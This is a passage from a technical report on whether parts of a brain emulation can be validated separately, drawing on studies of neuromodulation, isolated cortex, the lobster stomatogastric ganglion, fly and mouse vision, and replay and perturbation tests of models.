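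The percentages depend on which synapse strengths the team chose to simulate, so they shouldn't be taken as facts about lobsters. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. The best reply comes from measurements of the real ganglion, where Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold. Healthy animals therefore differ a lot, but much less than the simulated circuits, whose synapse strengths ranged more than thirtyfold.

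Degeneracy also appears in other kinds of modelling. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits that all produced the same order of events, although seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* used statistical inference on a pyloric model with 31 parameters and found that very different settings gave similar activity.

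### Telling similar circuits apart

Two circuits that behave the same in one neuromodulatory state can behave differently in another. Suppose a cell's firing rate depends on the sum of two conductances. If they are 30 and 10 in one version of the cell and 10 and 30 in another, the sum is 40 in both, and they fire at the same rate. A modulator that doubles the first conductance raises the sums to 70 and 50, so the two versions fire at different rates.

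Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring their circuits to work under several modulators might reduce the number that qualify. As a rough calculation, if a second state excluded as large a share of circuits as the first, about 10,000 of the 452,516 would remain. A third state would leave about 230 and a fourth about five. This is optimistic, because it assumes that passing in one state makes a circuit no more likely to pass in the next. Still, it suggests that a few well-chosen states could greatly reduce the number.

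Experiments on crabs support the general idea. Marder's laboratory changed the temperature, acidity and potassium around the circuit, and also applied modulators. All the animals coped well with quite large changes, but under extreme ones the rhythm broke down in ways that revealed differences between animals that had looked alike. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a 2022 study of the pyloric circuit, calls such differences "cryptic" variation.

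These experiments also show that a mild disturbance may not reveal the difference between two circuits. But if two models differ only at temperatures that would kill the crab, either may be good enough for predicting its stomach rhythm. A modeller who wants to reproduce what causes the rhythm in a particular crab still has to choose between them, and testing at extreme temperatures helps with that. Unlike lethal temperatures, modulators affect the animal every day, so a model that responds wrongly to them will be wrong in ordinary use.

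Ion channels may deserve more attention than synapses when validating an emulation. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 pyloric models with similar outputs but different parameters, each with a modulatory current added, and tested how well they tolerated changes. They tolerated changes to synapses better than changes to ion channels. This is a problem for anyone working from a connectome, which reveals little about the channels. But the result comes from a small circuit with its own pacemaker and may not hold in cortex.

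### Chemical signals between unconnected neurons

Researchers have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, so they can check how well the wiring predicts signals between neurons. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons while imaging calcium, a marker of activity, across the worm's head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted.

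Experiments on mutants explained part of the difference. Neurons store neuropeptides in containers called dense-core vesicles, and worms with impaired release of these vesicles lost some of the signals. Many of the affected pairs have no direct synapse. Some of the signals arrived in less than a second, so a modeller can't always treat neuropeptides as a slow background that stays constant during a trial.

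*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could signal to which through neuropeptides. It combines data on which genes each neuron expresses with biochemical tests of which peptides activate which receptors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, about as many as it has neurons, and researchers have identified 461 working pairs of peptide and receptor. The map shows which signals are possible, but not how much of a peptide any neuron is releasing at a given moment.

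*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) gave an earlier map of the monoamines, which include dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. The monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few neurons signalling to many others. This helps component testing, because recording those few neurons might reveal much of what a circuit receives. Peptides come from many more places, including the component itself, since some neurons have receptors for the peptides they release. The experimenter therefore has to supply the part of m that comes from outside the component, and the model has to generate the rest.

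The problem may be less severe in other animals than in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues warn against generalising from the worm because few of its neurons seem to fire spikes and it relies unusually heavily on other forms of signalling.

### Vision at rest and in motion

In flies and mice, the animal's state strongly affects how its visual neurons respond to the same stimulus. Maimon, Straw and Dickinson (2010), in *Active flight increases the gain of visual motion processing in Drosophila*, recorded from motion-sensitive neurons in tethered flies and found that the neurons' responses roughly doubled during flight. Suver, Mamiya and Dickinson (2012), in *Octopamine neurons mediate flight-induced modulation of visual processing in Drosophila*, traced the increase to octopamine. Applying octopamine to a resting fly had a similar effect, and silencing the neurons that release it removed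 the increase during flight.

*Modulation of Visual Responses by Behavioral State in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Niell and Stryker, 2010) reports a similar effect in mice. When a mouse began to run, most neurons in its primary visual cortex more than doubled their firing in response to a visual stimulus. Their spontaneous firing and stimulus preferences did not change, and responses in the thalamus did not increase.

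A cortical model fitted to a mouse standing still would therefore predict less than half the correct response during running. But it would pass tests of spontaneous firing in both states and of which stimuli each neuron prefers. A modeller could record the visual signals from the thalamus perfectly and still miss the change in response.

These effects are large but fairly simple. If the main effect of running is to double the response, one extra parameter may correct the model. The stomatogastric ganglion is harder to model because modulators there can switch neurons from one rhythm to another. Running also brings signals about movement, so the mouse result reflects more than neuromodulation.

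### Treating modulators as one more input

A component's response to neuromodulators can still be tested without the rest of the brain. Experimenters have long added modulators to isolated tissue, and modellers can add them to a simulated circuit. In the notation used earlier, y = F(x, m, s), m is another value they have to set.

*Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda* (2021) models neuromodulation in a detailed simulation of the striatum, a region involved in movement and learning. A fitting program first searches for changes to ion channels and receptors that reproduce dopamine's measured effects on each cell type. A second program then simulates the whole circuit as dopamine levels rise and fall. In the simulations, dopamine changed how excitable the network was, in line with its known effects. The model did not need to include dopamine-producing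 neurons, because it could use recorded or assumed dopamine levels as input.

Supplying the right amount of a modulator at the right place is harder. Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, notes that adding a modulator to the bath does not always have the same effect as its release by neurons. Those neurons often release several substances together, and feedback from the circuit can alter the timing, whereas a bath gives every cell the same steady dose of one chemical. Comparing a model with bathed tissue is therefore a useful test, but it may not reflect conditions in the animal.

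The number of conditions is a bigger obstacle. If a circuit responds to ten modulators, each of which can be low, medium or high, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An experimenter might settle for testing every pair of modulators. Each of the 45 pairs has nine combinations, which gives at most 405 settings. If the other eight modulators stay at their usual level, many of these settings are duplicates, and removing them leaves 201.

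| What the tests cover | Different settings | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Each modulator separately | 21 | 3.5 hours |
| Every pair | 201 | 33.5 hours |
| Every group of three | 1,161 | about 8 days |
| Every combination | 59,049 | about 410 days |

Testing modulators in pairs is feasible, but it would miss a case where the rhythm fails only when three are high together. With 100 modulators, even testing pairs would take 20,001 settings.

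In practice, far fewer combinations should need testing. A circuit responds only to modulators for which it has receptors, and maps like the worm's show which ones those are. If several modulators act through the same ion current, a modeller can vary that current instead of testing each chemical. Most importantly, not all combinations occur naturally. Hunger, sleep and fear each change many modulators together, so an experimenter could concentrate on the mixtures found in a living animal. Joining the components would not remove the coverage problem, because the whole brain has to be tested in those states too.

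### What researchers can measure so far

To find the natural mixtures, researchers must measure the modulators in a behaving animal, and their tools are limited. Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the available sensors, which are mostly engineered proteins that glow when they bind a particular chemical. For the mouse, they list sensors for five classic modulators, including dopamine and serotonin, and for seven neuropeptides or small peptide families, but studies of mouse brain tissue have found 500 to 850 peptides.

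That comparison makes coverage look worse than it is. Only about half of those peptides are classical neuropeptides, and they come from some 40 to 45 genes, which can each produce several. Counted by gene, the seven sensors cover perhaps a sixth of the total. Even where a sensor exists, researchers may not have used it throughout the brain or alongside the others in the same animal. In larval zebrafish, sensors work for dopamine and noradrenaline, among others, but the more than 100 neuropeptides known in the brain are still hard to measure.

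Zanichelli and colleagues found that most brain models still left out neuromodulation, and that no worm simulation included neuropeptides. A whole-brain fly model published by Shiu and colleagues in 2024 treats neurons that release dopamine, octopamine or serotonin as if they simply excited their targets, yet 91% of its 164 experimental predictions were correct. This shows that a model can answer some questions well without neuromodulation, but most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming circuits, so neuromodulation may still matter elsewhere.

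Behaviour can also stand in for the missing measurements of m. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict activity in mouse visual cortex from the film the mouse was watching, its running speed and its pupil position. The behavioural inputs let the model adjust its predictions to the animal's state without modulator measurements. However, the network is a simulation rather than an emulation, and two states that look the same from outside may involve different chemicals.

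By 2026, modellers were studying how modulators interact with the slower processes by which neurons regulate themselves. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* describes the principles of neuromodulation as still incompletely understood. Neurons replace their ion channels and receptors over hours to weeks, and they adjust the numbers to keep their activity near a target. The same dose of a modulator may therefore have a different effect a week later. An emulation meant to run for weeks has to account for these changes, although a test lasting an hour can safely ignore most of them.

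## Do living circuits keep their normal activity when cut off from the brain?

Physiologists can observe what a circuit does without its surroundings, rather than only inferring it from a model. For about a century, they have cut pieces out of nervous systems and recorded from them. Some pieces, such as the circuits that drive breathing, keep a recognisable version of their normal activity, but cerebral cortex mostly does not.

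### Single neurons in a slice

A cortical neuron in a living animal receives a constant barrage of synaptic inputs, and each input briefly opens channels in its membrane. A slice contains the same kinds of cell, but the barrage has largely stopped. With fewer channels open, the membrane leaks less and its electrical resistance R rises. Two rules show why that matters:

V = I R and τ = R C

Here V is how far a steady current I moves the cell's voltage, C is the membrane's capacitance, and τ is the time constant, which measures how long an input's effect lasts. According to *Membrane Properties and the Balance between Excitation and Inhibition Control Gamma-Frequency Oscillations*, a modelling paper, background input in the living brain lowers both R and τ by 50–80%. If τ is 20 milliseconds in a slice and 7 in the brain, then 10 milliseconds after an input arrives, 61% of its effect remains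 in the slice but only 24% in the brain. Two inputs 10 milliseconds apart that together trigger a spike in the slice may therefore fail to do so in the animal. When realistic background input was added to a simulated network in the same paper, the network's rhythms sped up into the range of 20–60 cycles per second, closer to those of real cortex.

Modellers could fit a neuron to slice recordings and then add the missing background, but this would be enough only if the background were the only difference. *Cellular and Network Contributions to Excitability of Layer 5 Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a study of rat cells, raises the question of whether it is. For at least one kind of cell, adding the background isn't enough. *Differences in the Electrophysiological Properties of Mouse Somatosensory Layer 2/3 Neurons* reports that these neurons differ between slice and living brain in their resistance,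 spike shape and response to increasing input. Even when the experimenters raised the conductance of slice neurons to the level found in the resting animal, the neurons didn't behave like those in the brain. The remaining difference seems to lie in the cells themselves. This is a problem for models like the rat cortex of Isbister and colleagues, whose neurons were fitted in a dish and then given a background conductance.

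Some properties may carry over better. In *Computationally going where experiments cannot*, Guet-McCreight and Skinner (2020) bombarded detailed models of two inhibitory hippocampal cells with simulated synaptic input until their voltage and firing resembled those of cells in a living animal. Many of the ion currents changed in size, but their timing relative to one another stayed mostly the same. This remains a prediction, because no one has measured all these currents at once in a real cell.

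The fluid around a slice also affects its activity, because calcium outside the cell triggers the release of transmitter at synapses. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* gives the calcium concentration as 1–1.3 millimolar in the living brain and 2 or more in the slice experiments it draws on. Experimenters use the higher concentration partly because it makes synaptic responses larger, which helps them find connected cells, according to *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit*.

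Calcium concentration can have a large effect on a synapse. In *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, raising calcium from 1 to 4 millimolar increased the chance that a hippocampal synapse released transmitter from 0.26 to 0.87. Calcium also affects how synapses change with experience. When the calcium-based plasticity model ran at 1.2 millimolar, synaptic strength changed less, and strengthening a synapse required stimulation at 30 pulses per second or more. Modellers can correct for calcium if they know how each kind of synapse depends on it, but few plasticity experiments have used the lower concentration.

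### Slow activity in isolated cortex

A slice of cortex is nearly silent in a conventional bath. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, a review, describes how Sanchez-Vives and McCormick made slices of ferret cortex active in 2000 by lowering magnesium in the bath from 2 to 1 millimolar and calcium from 2 to 1.2, and raising potassium from 2.5 to 3.5. The slices then switched between activity and silence about once every three seconds, much as cortex does in deep sleep, though more slowly.

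Local connections are therefore enough to produce an organised rhythm, and much of the silence in earlier slices was due to the solution they were kept in. But this rhythm is characteristic of sleep. *Rhythmic network activity in human brain slices* reports a similar pattern in human tissue, where slow waves can appear spontaneously but faster rhythms usually require drugs, altered ion concentrations or electrical stimulation.

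Cortex isolated inside a living animal keeps its blood supply, which avoids the problem of the bath. In 29 anaesthetised cats, experimenters slid a curved knife under the surface of the cortex and cut free a slab about 10 by 6 millimetres. The intact cortex next to the slab oscillated slowly, a little less than once a second. The slabs were silent for up to a minute at a time between bursts of activity lasting a second or two. Six of the 29 slabs showed no spontaneous bursts, though a small electric shock could trigger a burst in four of those six.

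The individual cells had also changed. Their average resistance was 49 megohms, against 22 in intact cortex, and their resting voltage was about 8 millivolts lower. When injected with current, 39% of them fired bursts of spikes, roughly twice the usual share. A slight depolarising current made one of these bursting cells fire single spikes instead. Sorting neurons into types by how they fired in the slab would therefore have misclassified many of them.

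The experimenters also isolated a whole fold of cortex, about 30 by 20 millimetres, in six other cats. Its slow activity was nearly as frequent as in intact tissue. Their explanation was that synapses occasionally release a packet of transmitter without any spike. By chance, enough packets may arrive together to make one neuron fire, and its neighbours spread the activity. More neurons mean more chances. If each of N neurons starts a burst with probability p per second, and the tissue needs r seconds to recover, the average time between bursts is roughly

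T = r + 1/(N p)

The team's more detailed calculation gave a burst every 24 seconds for a slab of 10 million neurons and every 4.9 seconds for a fold with 100 million. Fitting the simple formula to those two intervals gives a recovery time of about 2.8 seconds. For a billion neurons, the fitted formula predicts a burst every 3 seconds, while the detailed calculation, in which recovery is gradual, gives one about every 2 seconds.

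This is also a good isolated test, because it compared tissue alone with a model alone, and both lacked the rest of the brain. The slab's activity was abnormal for a cat, and the model reproduced that abnormal activity, as a correct model of a slab should. This supports the model's account of how activity starts and spreads from cell to cell. It gives little reason to trust the same model in a waking animal, where neurons are rarely silent long enough for stray packets to matter. The cats were under anaesthetic throughout, so even the intact cortex was in a sleep-like state.

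### A disconnected hemisphere in an awake patient

Evidence from waking brains comes from an operation for severe epilepsy called hemispherotomy. Surgeons cut the fibres that connect the diseased cortex, often an entire hemisphere, to the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. Afterwards the patient is awake, but the disconnected cortex receives almost no outside signals.

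Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had undergone surgery to disconnect part of the cortex. Surgeons had disconnected a hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had a recording from 19 scalp electrodes while awake, up to a year before the operation, and another between seven months and three years after it. The researchers removed all stretches with signs of epileptic activity and kept at least three minutes of quiet wakefulness per recording.

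They then measured how the power P of the signal falls off as frequency f rises. On logarithmic scales the decline is close to a straight line:

log P = a + β log f

The slope β is called the spectral exponent. At a slope of −2, power drops a hundredfold between 1 and 10 cycles per second, and at −3 it drops a thousandfold. A steeper slope means slow activity dominates, as in deep sleep.

After surgery, the slope became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with recordings from 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime session. The connected side matched wakefulness, and the disconnected side fell between the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep. But the disconnected cortex only partly resembled sleeping cortex, and was in a state that intact cortex does not normally enter. Its slow waves were weaker and longer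 than a sleeping child's, and it lacked sleep spindles, which are brief rhythms that depend on the thalamus.

The other hemisphere had also lost its connections to the disconnected one, but it showed no significant slowing. Colombo and colleagues infer that the important loss was input from below the cortex. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a sleep study of patients whose surgeons had cut only the link between the hemispheres, likewise found that this cut does not make one hemisphere sleep alone. Some missing inputs therefore matter much more than others. For many purposes, a model of one hemisphere might be able to omit the other, but not the thalamus and brainstem. Disconnecting a hemisphere can't show which of those two matters more, because it removes ordinary signals from the thalamus and neuromodulators from the brainstem at the same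 time.

The cortex in these children was diseased, and its slope was already slightly steeper than the other side's before surgery. Scalp electrodes blur the activity of large areas, so they could have missed small patches of wake-like activity. But the change after surgery was consistent and was still present up to three years later. Any adjustments the neurons made in that time had not restored the activity of waking cortex.

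### Movement signals across the brain

Cutting tissue is a drastic way to learn what its inputs do. Recordings from intact animals show what information normally reaches a region, even when textbooks associate the region with a different function.

The largest such survey is by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. A striped pattern appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. The researchers then tried to work out what the mouse was seeing or doing from the activity of neurons in each area.

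Researchers could estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 brain areas with enough data. Activity in nearly every area also indicated whether the mouse had just received a reward, probably in large part because rewarded mice lick. Visual signals were much more confined. With other variables held constant, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right stimuli in the first tenth of a second, while 4% distinguished the mouse's upcoming choice.

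Much of the activity relates to movements that have nothing to do with a task. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, filmed mice as they made practised decisions and found that fidgeting and other uninstructed movements dominated activity across the cortex. Differences between trials that researchers often dismiss as noise partly reflected these movements. Another 2019 experiment recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex, mostly in darkness, and found that a mouse's facial movements predicted about a fifth of the variation in the neurons' spontaneous activity.

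The pattern also appears in animals other than mice. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* describes activity across the fly's brain during walking and cites similar findings in worms and zebrafish. Yet experimenters can often trigger a behaviour by activating a small group of neurons. According to *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain*, locomotion is accompanied by more extensive activity than is needed to produce it.

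Almost any region a component test examines will therefore have boundary inputs related to movement, and a test on a motionless animal or a slice leaves them out. It is less clear how much this omission matters. A signal may be detectable in an area and still have little influence there, and Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced areas involved in a task with little effect on behaviour. In the recordings of visual cortex, pictures and facial movements also changed the pattern of activity in largely separate ways, overlapping mainly in the overall level of firing. A model without movement signals might therefore predict fairly well which picture a mouse is seeing, but predict the moment-to-moment activity of the neurons badly. Video of the mouse's face would supply some of the missing information, but most of the variation would remain unexplained.

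### Circuits that work alone

The preBötzinger complex, a small region of the brainstem, helps set the rhythm of breathing. In 1991 Jeffrey Smith and colleagues showed that a thin slice of a newborn rat's brainstem containing this region keeps producing regular bursts of activity, which travel along a nerve that normally drives the tongue. Experimenters usually have to add potassium to keep the neurons excitable, and the slice's rhythm is slower than the intact animal's. Its bursts also begin abruptly and fade, whereas in normal breathing the activity builds up during each breath.

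Smith's group later cut through a rat's brainstem in stages to see what each part adds. With the brainstem intact, the breathing cycle had three phases: breathing in, an early phase of breathing out and a late one. Without the pons, the upper part of this system, the cycle had two phases. When only the region around the preBötzinger complex remained, it produced just a repeated burst for breathing in. Testing that region in isolation could therefore validate a model of the burst, but not a model of the full breathing cycle.

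Like the crab's stomach circuit, the spinal cord of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, makes its own rhythm as long as a chemical keeps it active. When the cord is removed from the animal and bathed in a drug that imitates the transmitter glutamate, it produces waves of activity that alternate between left and right as they do in swimming. Bending the cord back and forth can shift the rhythm, because stretch sensors at its edges normally signal how the body is moving.

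The retina's activity stays close to normal in isolation for a different reason. Its natural input is light, which an experimenter can measure and reproduce exactly. Nearly all of its output leaves through the optic nerve, and in mammals few fibres return from the brain. Researchers can lay a piece of retina on a grid of electrodes, project a film onto it and record the spikes it would have sent to the brain. The match with a living eye is imperfect. For instance, light-sensitive pigment wears out without the layer of cells that normally renews it, and the film has to imitate the eye's small movements. Experimenters can identify and work on both problems.

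*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's motion vision with a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which cells connect and the relative strength of connections between the same two types. Data on transmitters and receptors fixed whether each connection excites or inhibits. That left 734 free parameters: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and one overall strength for each kind of connection.

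The team showed the network film sequences and adjusted these parameters until a simple decoder could estimate motion in the scene from the network's activity. They did not fit the parameters to any recordings of neurons. Because different settings might do this equally well, they trained 50 versions and examined the ten best. Then they compared the predictions with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

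For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cell responds more to brightening or to darkening. The ten best versions of the model, taken together, predicted this correctly for all 32. The test is easier than it looks, because versions with random parameters also did well as long as the wiring and the signs of the connections were correct. Predicting sensitivity to direction was harder. The network correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells are the fly's motion detectors, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to dark ones, but the random versions mostly failed to do so. One of the model's errors was predicting that Tm4 cells would respond to a small flash in the opposite way from the real cells.

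The 50 versions also show that training can produce models that perform similarly but work differently inside. In some versions, one subtype of T4 cell correctly preferred upward motion, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so performance alone barely separated them. In the versions with the wrong direction, two cell types that feed into T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring T4's direction preference was enough to pick out the versions that also had those two cell types right.

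This model simulates one component without the rest of the brain, yet it predicts how neurons respond in flies with whole brains. It leaves out neuromodulation and electrical synapses, so it can't reproduce the doubling of visual responses during flight. It predicts preferences and the general shape of responses better than exact voltages. Part of the team has since extended the approach to movement. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on a conference talk, they connected the wiring of the fly's nerve cord to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, neurons that carry commands down from the brain showed activity like that of a turning fly.

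The circuits that work alone either generate their own rhythm or have a natural input that an experimenter can supply, and the visual ones receive relatively little feedback from the rest of the brain. Most of the cortex lacks these advantages, because its inputs come from many regions that it also influences, and the activity it generates by itself resembles sleep. Physiologists chose to study the retina and the lamprey's spinal cord because they survive in a dish, so the number of famous examples is weak evidence of what share of the brain would work alone.

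### Emergence and accuracy

Some neuroscientists describe circuit activity as emergent. *The brain activity map* (Yuste, 2013) argued for recording complete circuits on the grounds that their function arises from the coordinated activity of many neurons. If so, testing parts separately might seem pointless, because the individual parts would lack that function.

A small example shows what does and doesn't follow. Take two neurons, with activities x and y, that excite each other with strength w:

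τ dx/dt = −x + w y

τ dy/dt = −y + w x

Alone, each neuron's activity dies away with a time constant τ, say 10 milliseconds. Adding the equations shows that their combined activity dies away with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If w is 0.9, that is 100 milliseconds. The pair therefore has a memory ten times longer than either neuron's, which recording from either neuron alone would not reveal. But the memory depends only on τ and w, so an experimenter who had measured both in separate tests could have calculated it in advance.

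Emergence in this sense does not prevent researchers from validating parts, because no experiment described here requires a whole to have properties that its parts and their connections do not determine. When a model assembled from parts behaves unexpectedly, a more likely explanation is that its builders left out an influence, such as the electric fields between neighbouring cells or the action of glia.

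The practical obstacle is accuracy. If w in the example is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the memory lasts 200 milliseconds instead of 100, so an error of less than 6% in one connection doubles the memory's duration. Few measurements of synapses are that accurate, and a connectome leaves many other parameters unknown.

Recovering a network's activity from its wiring diagram is easier when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, whose true parameters they knew. They rebuilt each network from its wiring diagram and trained the copy on the same task. When 10% of possible connections existed, the activity of neurons in the copy correlated with the original at 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation was 0.38. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparseness. Another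 problem is how much small errors grow once many components are joined.

### Is the brain nearly decomposable?

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon described when a system can be studied in pieces. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently, and over long periods it depends on the others only through their average behaviour. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so predicting how one room will change over a day requires only the average temperature of the others.

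Cortex fits this description poorly. If it fit well, a modeller could replace the rest of the brain with a slowly changing average, much as some cortical models replace it with a constant current. But most excitatory synapses in a small column come from outside it, and signals between areas are fast. In mouse recordings by Meshulam and colleagues, visual signals took about 34 milliseconds to develop in the thalamus, 42 in the primary visual cortex, and 57 and 78 in two further visual areas. The delays between areas are not much longer than the time constants of single neurons, so there is no clear gap between fast events inside a component and slow ones outside it.

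Other parts of nervous systems may come closer to keeping their normal activity when cut off. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* calculated how activity would spread through the fly's brain if neurons simply added up their inputs. Although short paths link almost any two neurons, the activity was best described by small, largely independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group had little effect outside it. This result comes from a simplified model and is hard to reconcile with the widespread activity seen in walking flies. Both could be true if a few signals about movement reach the whole brain while most computation stays local. Stimulating the groups in real flies would help settle the question.

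William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, philosophers of science, took up Simon's idea in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They treat decomposition as a strategy that scientists try first, knowing that it may fail. It works when what a part does depends mainly on the part itself, and runs into trouble when the system's organisation determines what each part does, as happens with extensive feedback. In fermentation, for example, biochemists could isolate the enzymes and learn from studying them, but could not understand their roles one at a time. To explain how the process ran in a living cell, they had to work out how later steps regenerate substances that earlier steps need.

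Some critics think brains are even less like Simon's building. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013 that certain neural systems can't be explained by splitting them into parts with separate functions, and the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa makes a similar case in *The Entangled Brain* (2022). The brain-wide maps partly support them, since no short list of regions accounts for a mouse's choice.

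But their target is an explanation of what a region is for, which may require knowing what the rest of the brain is doing. An emulation needs to predict how the region's neurons will respond to a specified input in a specified chemical state, which requires only a correct account of those neurons and their connections. A brain could be impossible to divide into functions and still consist of parts that follow local rules, just as the two neurons above share a memory that belongs to neither. In such a brain, it would be a mistake to test a circuit against its supposed role in memory or choice, but it would still make sense to test its response to the inputs it receives in a living animal.

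## Can a component be tested in place, with its real inputs?

If experimenters record a component's real inputs in a living animal, they can run a model of the component on those inputs without modeling the rest of the brain. Research groups have done versions of this for the visual cortex and the hippocampus. The main obstacle is that researchers can record only a small share of the signals that enter most components.

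The easiest test of this kind is to give the model a recording and check whether it reproduces what the real circuit did. In harder tests, the model has to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried yet, or replace a living neuron while the rest of the circuit keeps running.

### Replaying recorded inputs

In a replay test, the modeller fits the model to part of a recording and tests it on the rest. A replayed input keeps the timing and correlations of the original, unlike the random noise used in many isolated tests.

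Researchers have used replay on the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. One part of it, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues at the University of Southern California built a model that predicts the spikes of CA1 neurons from spikes recorded in CA3. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* names the statistical test they use to check it. At each moment the model gives an expected firing rate λ(t). Between one real spike and the next, this rate adds up to

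z = ∫ λ(t) dt

For example, if the predicted rate is a steady 10 spikes per second and the next spike comes after 0.1 seconds, z is 1. If the predicted rates are right, the values of z follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the test measures how far the actual values depart from that distribution. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, this test and cross-validation confirmed that the model predicted CA1 spikes accurately in eight patients with epilepsy.

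Passing this test does not establish that the model handles its CA3 input correctly. The test checks only whether the predicted rates fit the spikes, given whatever information the model uses. The CA1 model also uses feedback from each neuron's own earlier spikes, and a model that used only that feedback could pass too. To check how the model handles the CA3 input, a modeller would have to remove that input and see how much worse the predictions get. CA1 also receives signals from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, as *Advances in neuroprostheses* notes, but the model does not include them.

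Tests in the visual cortex cover far more neurons. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice that were watching films. They trained the core of a neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then kept the core fixed and fitted only the outer parts to each new mouse. Their score corrects for noise in the recordings:

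score = (correlation of prediction with recording) / (highest correlation a perfect model could reach)

With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the network scored above 0.65 for the median neuron on films it had not seen. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well. The square of the score is the share of predictable variation that the network explains, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%.

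This test replays the film and measurements of the mouse's behaviour as input, so the network has to imitate the retina, thalamus and cortex together. A good score doesn't show which of them it imitates accurately. The microscope captured about six or seven images per second and recorded only excitatory neurons, so the test can't check inhibitory cells or millisecond timing.

The score is also unaffected by some errors that would matter in an emulation. A model that always predicted half the correct response would score as well as a perfect one, because correlation doesn't depend on overall size. This may partly explain why removing the information about running and pupil size lowered the network's accuracy by only 2.8%, even though running can double a visual neuron's response.

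Replay is also open loop, so it misses what feedback would do to an error. Suppose a region multiplies its input by G, and the rest of the brain sends half of the output back as extra input. With an outside signal of 1, the output y settles where

y = G (1 + 0.5 y), so y = G / (1 − 0.5 G)

If G is 1 in the real region, the total input and output are both 2. A model with G = 1.1 would turn that recorded input into 2.2, an error of 10%. If the same model replaced the region in the living brain, its output would feed back and settle at 2.44, an error of 22%. Feedback can also reduce errors. If the rest of the brain subtracted half of the output instead of adding it, the closed-loop error would be about 6%, less than the 10% error in the replay test.

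### Predicting the effect of a change

A model can pass a replay test even if it gets the causes of a neuron's activity wrong. Suppose neurons A and B are not connected, but an unrecorded neuron excites both. If the shared signal and each neuron's own noise vary by the same amount, the best prediction from A's activity is that B will deviate from its average by half as much as A does. This rule will work as well on new recordings as on old ones. But if an experimenter makes A fire ten extra spikes, the rule will predict five extra spikes in B when there will be none.

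Perturbation tests can detect such mistakes. In 2019, a team ran one in the mouse visual cortex, called an inception loop, by changing what the animals saw. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice while the animals looked at 5,000 natural images, and trained a neural network to predict the responses. They then used the network to design the image that should most excite each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same mice.

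Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the network's image than to one based on a simpler, linear model. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while only 10 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image. In one mouse, the team searched 5,000 new natural images for the patch that should excite each neuron most. The network's image excited 114 of the 150 neurons more strongly than that patch did.

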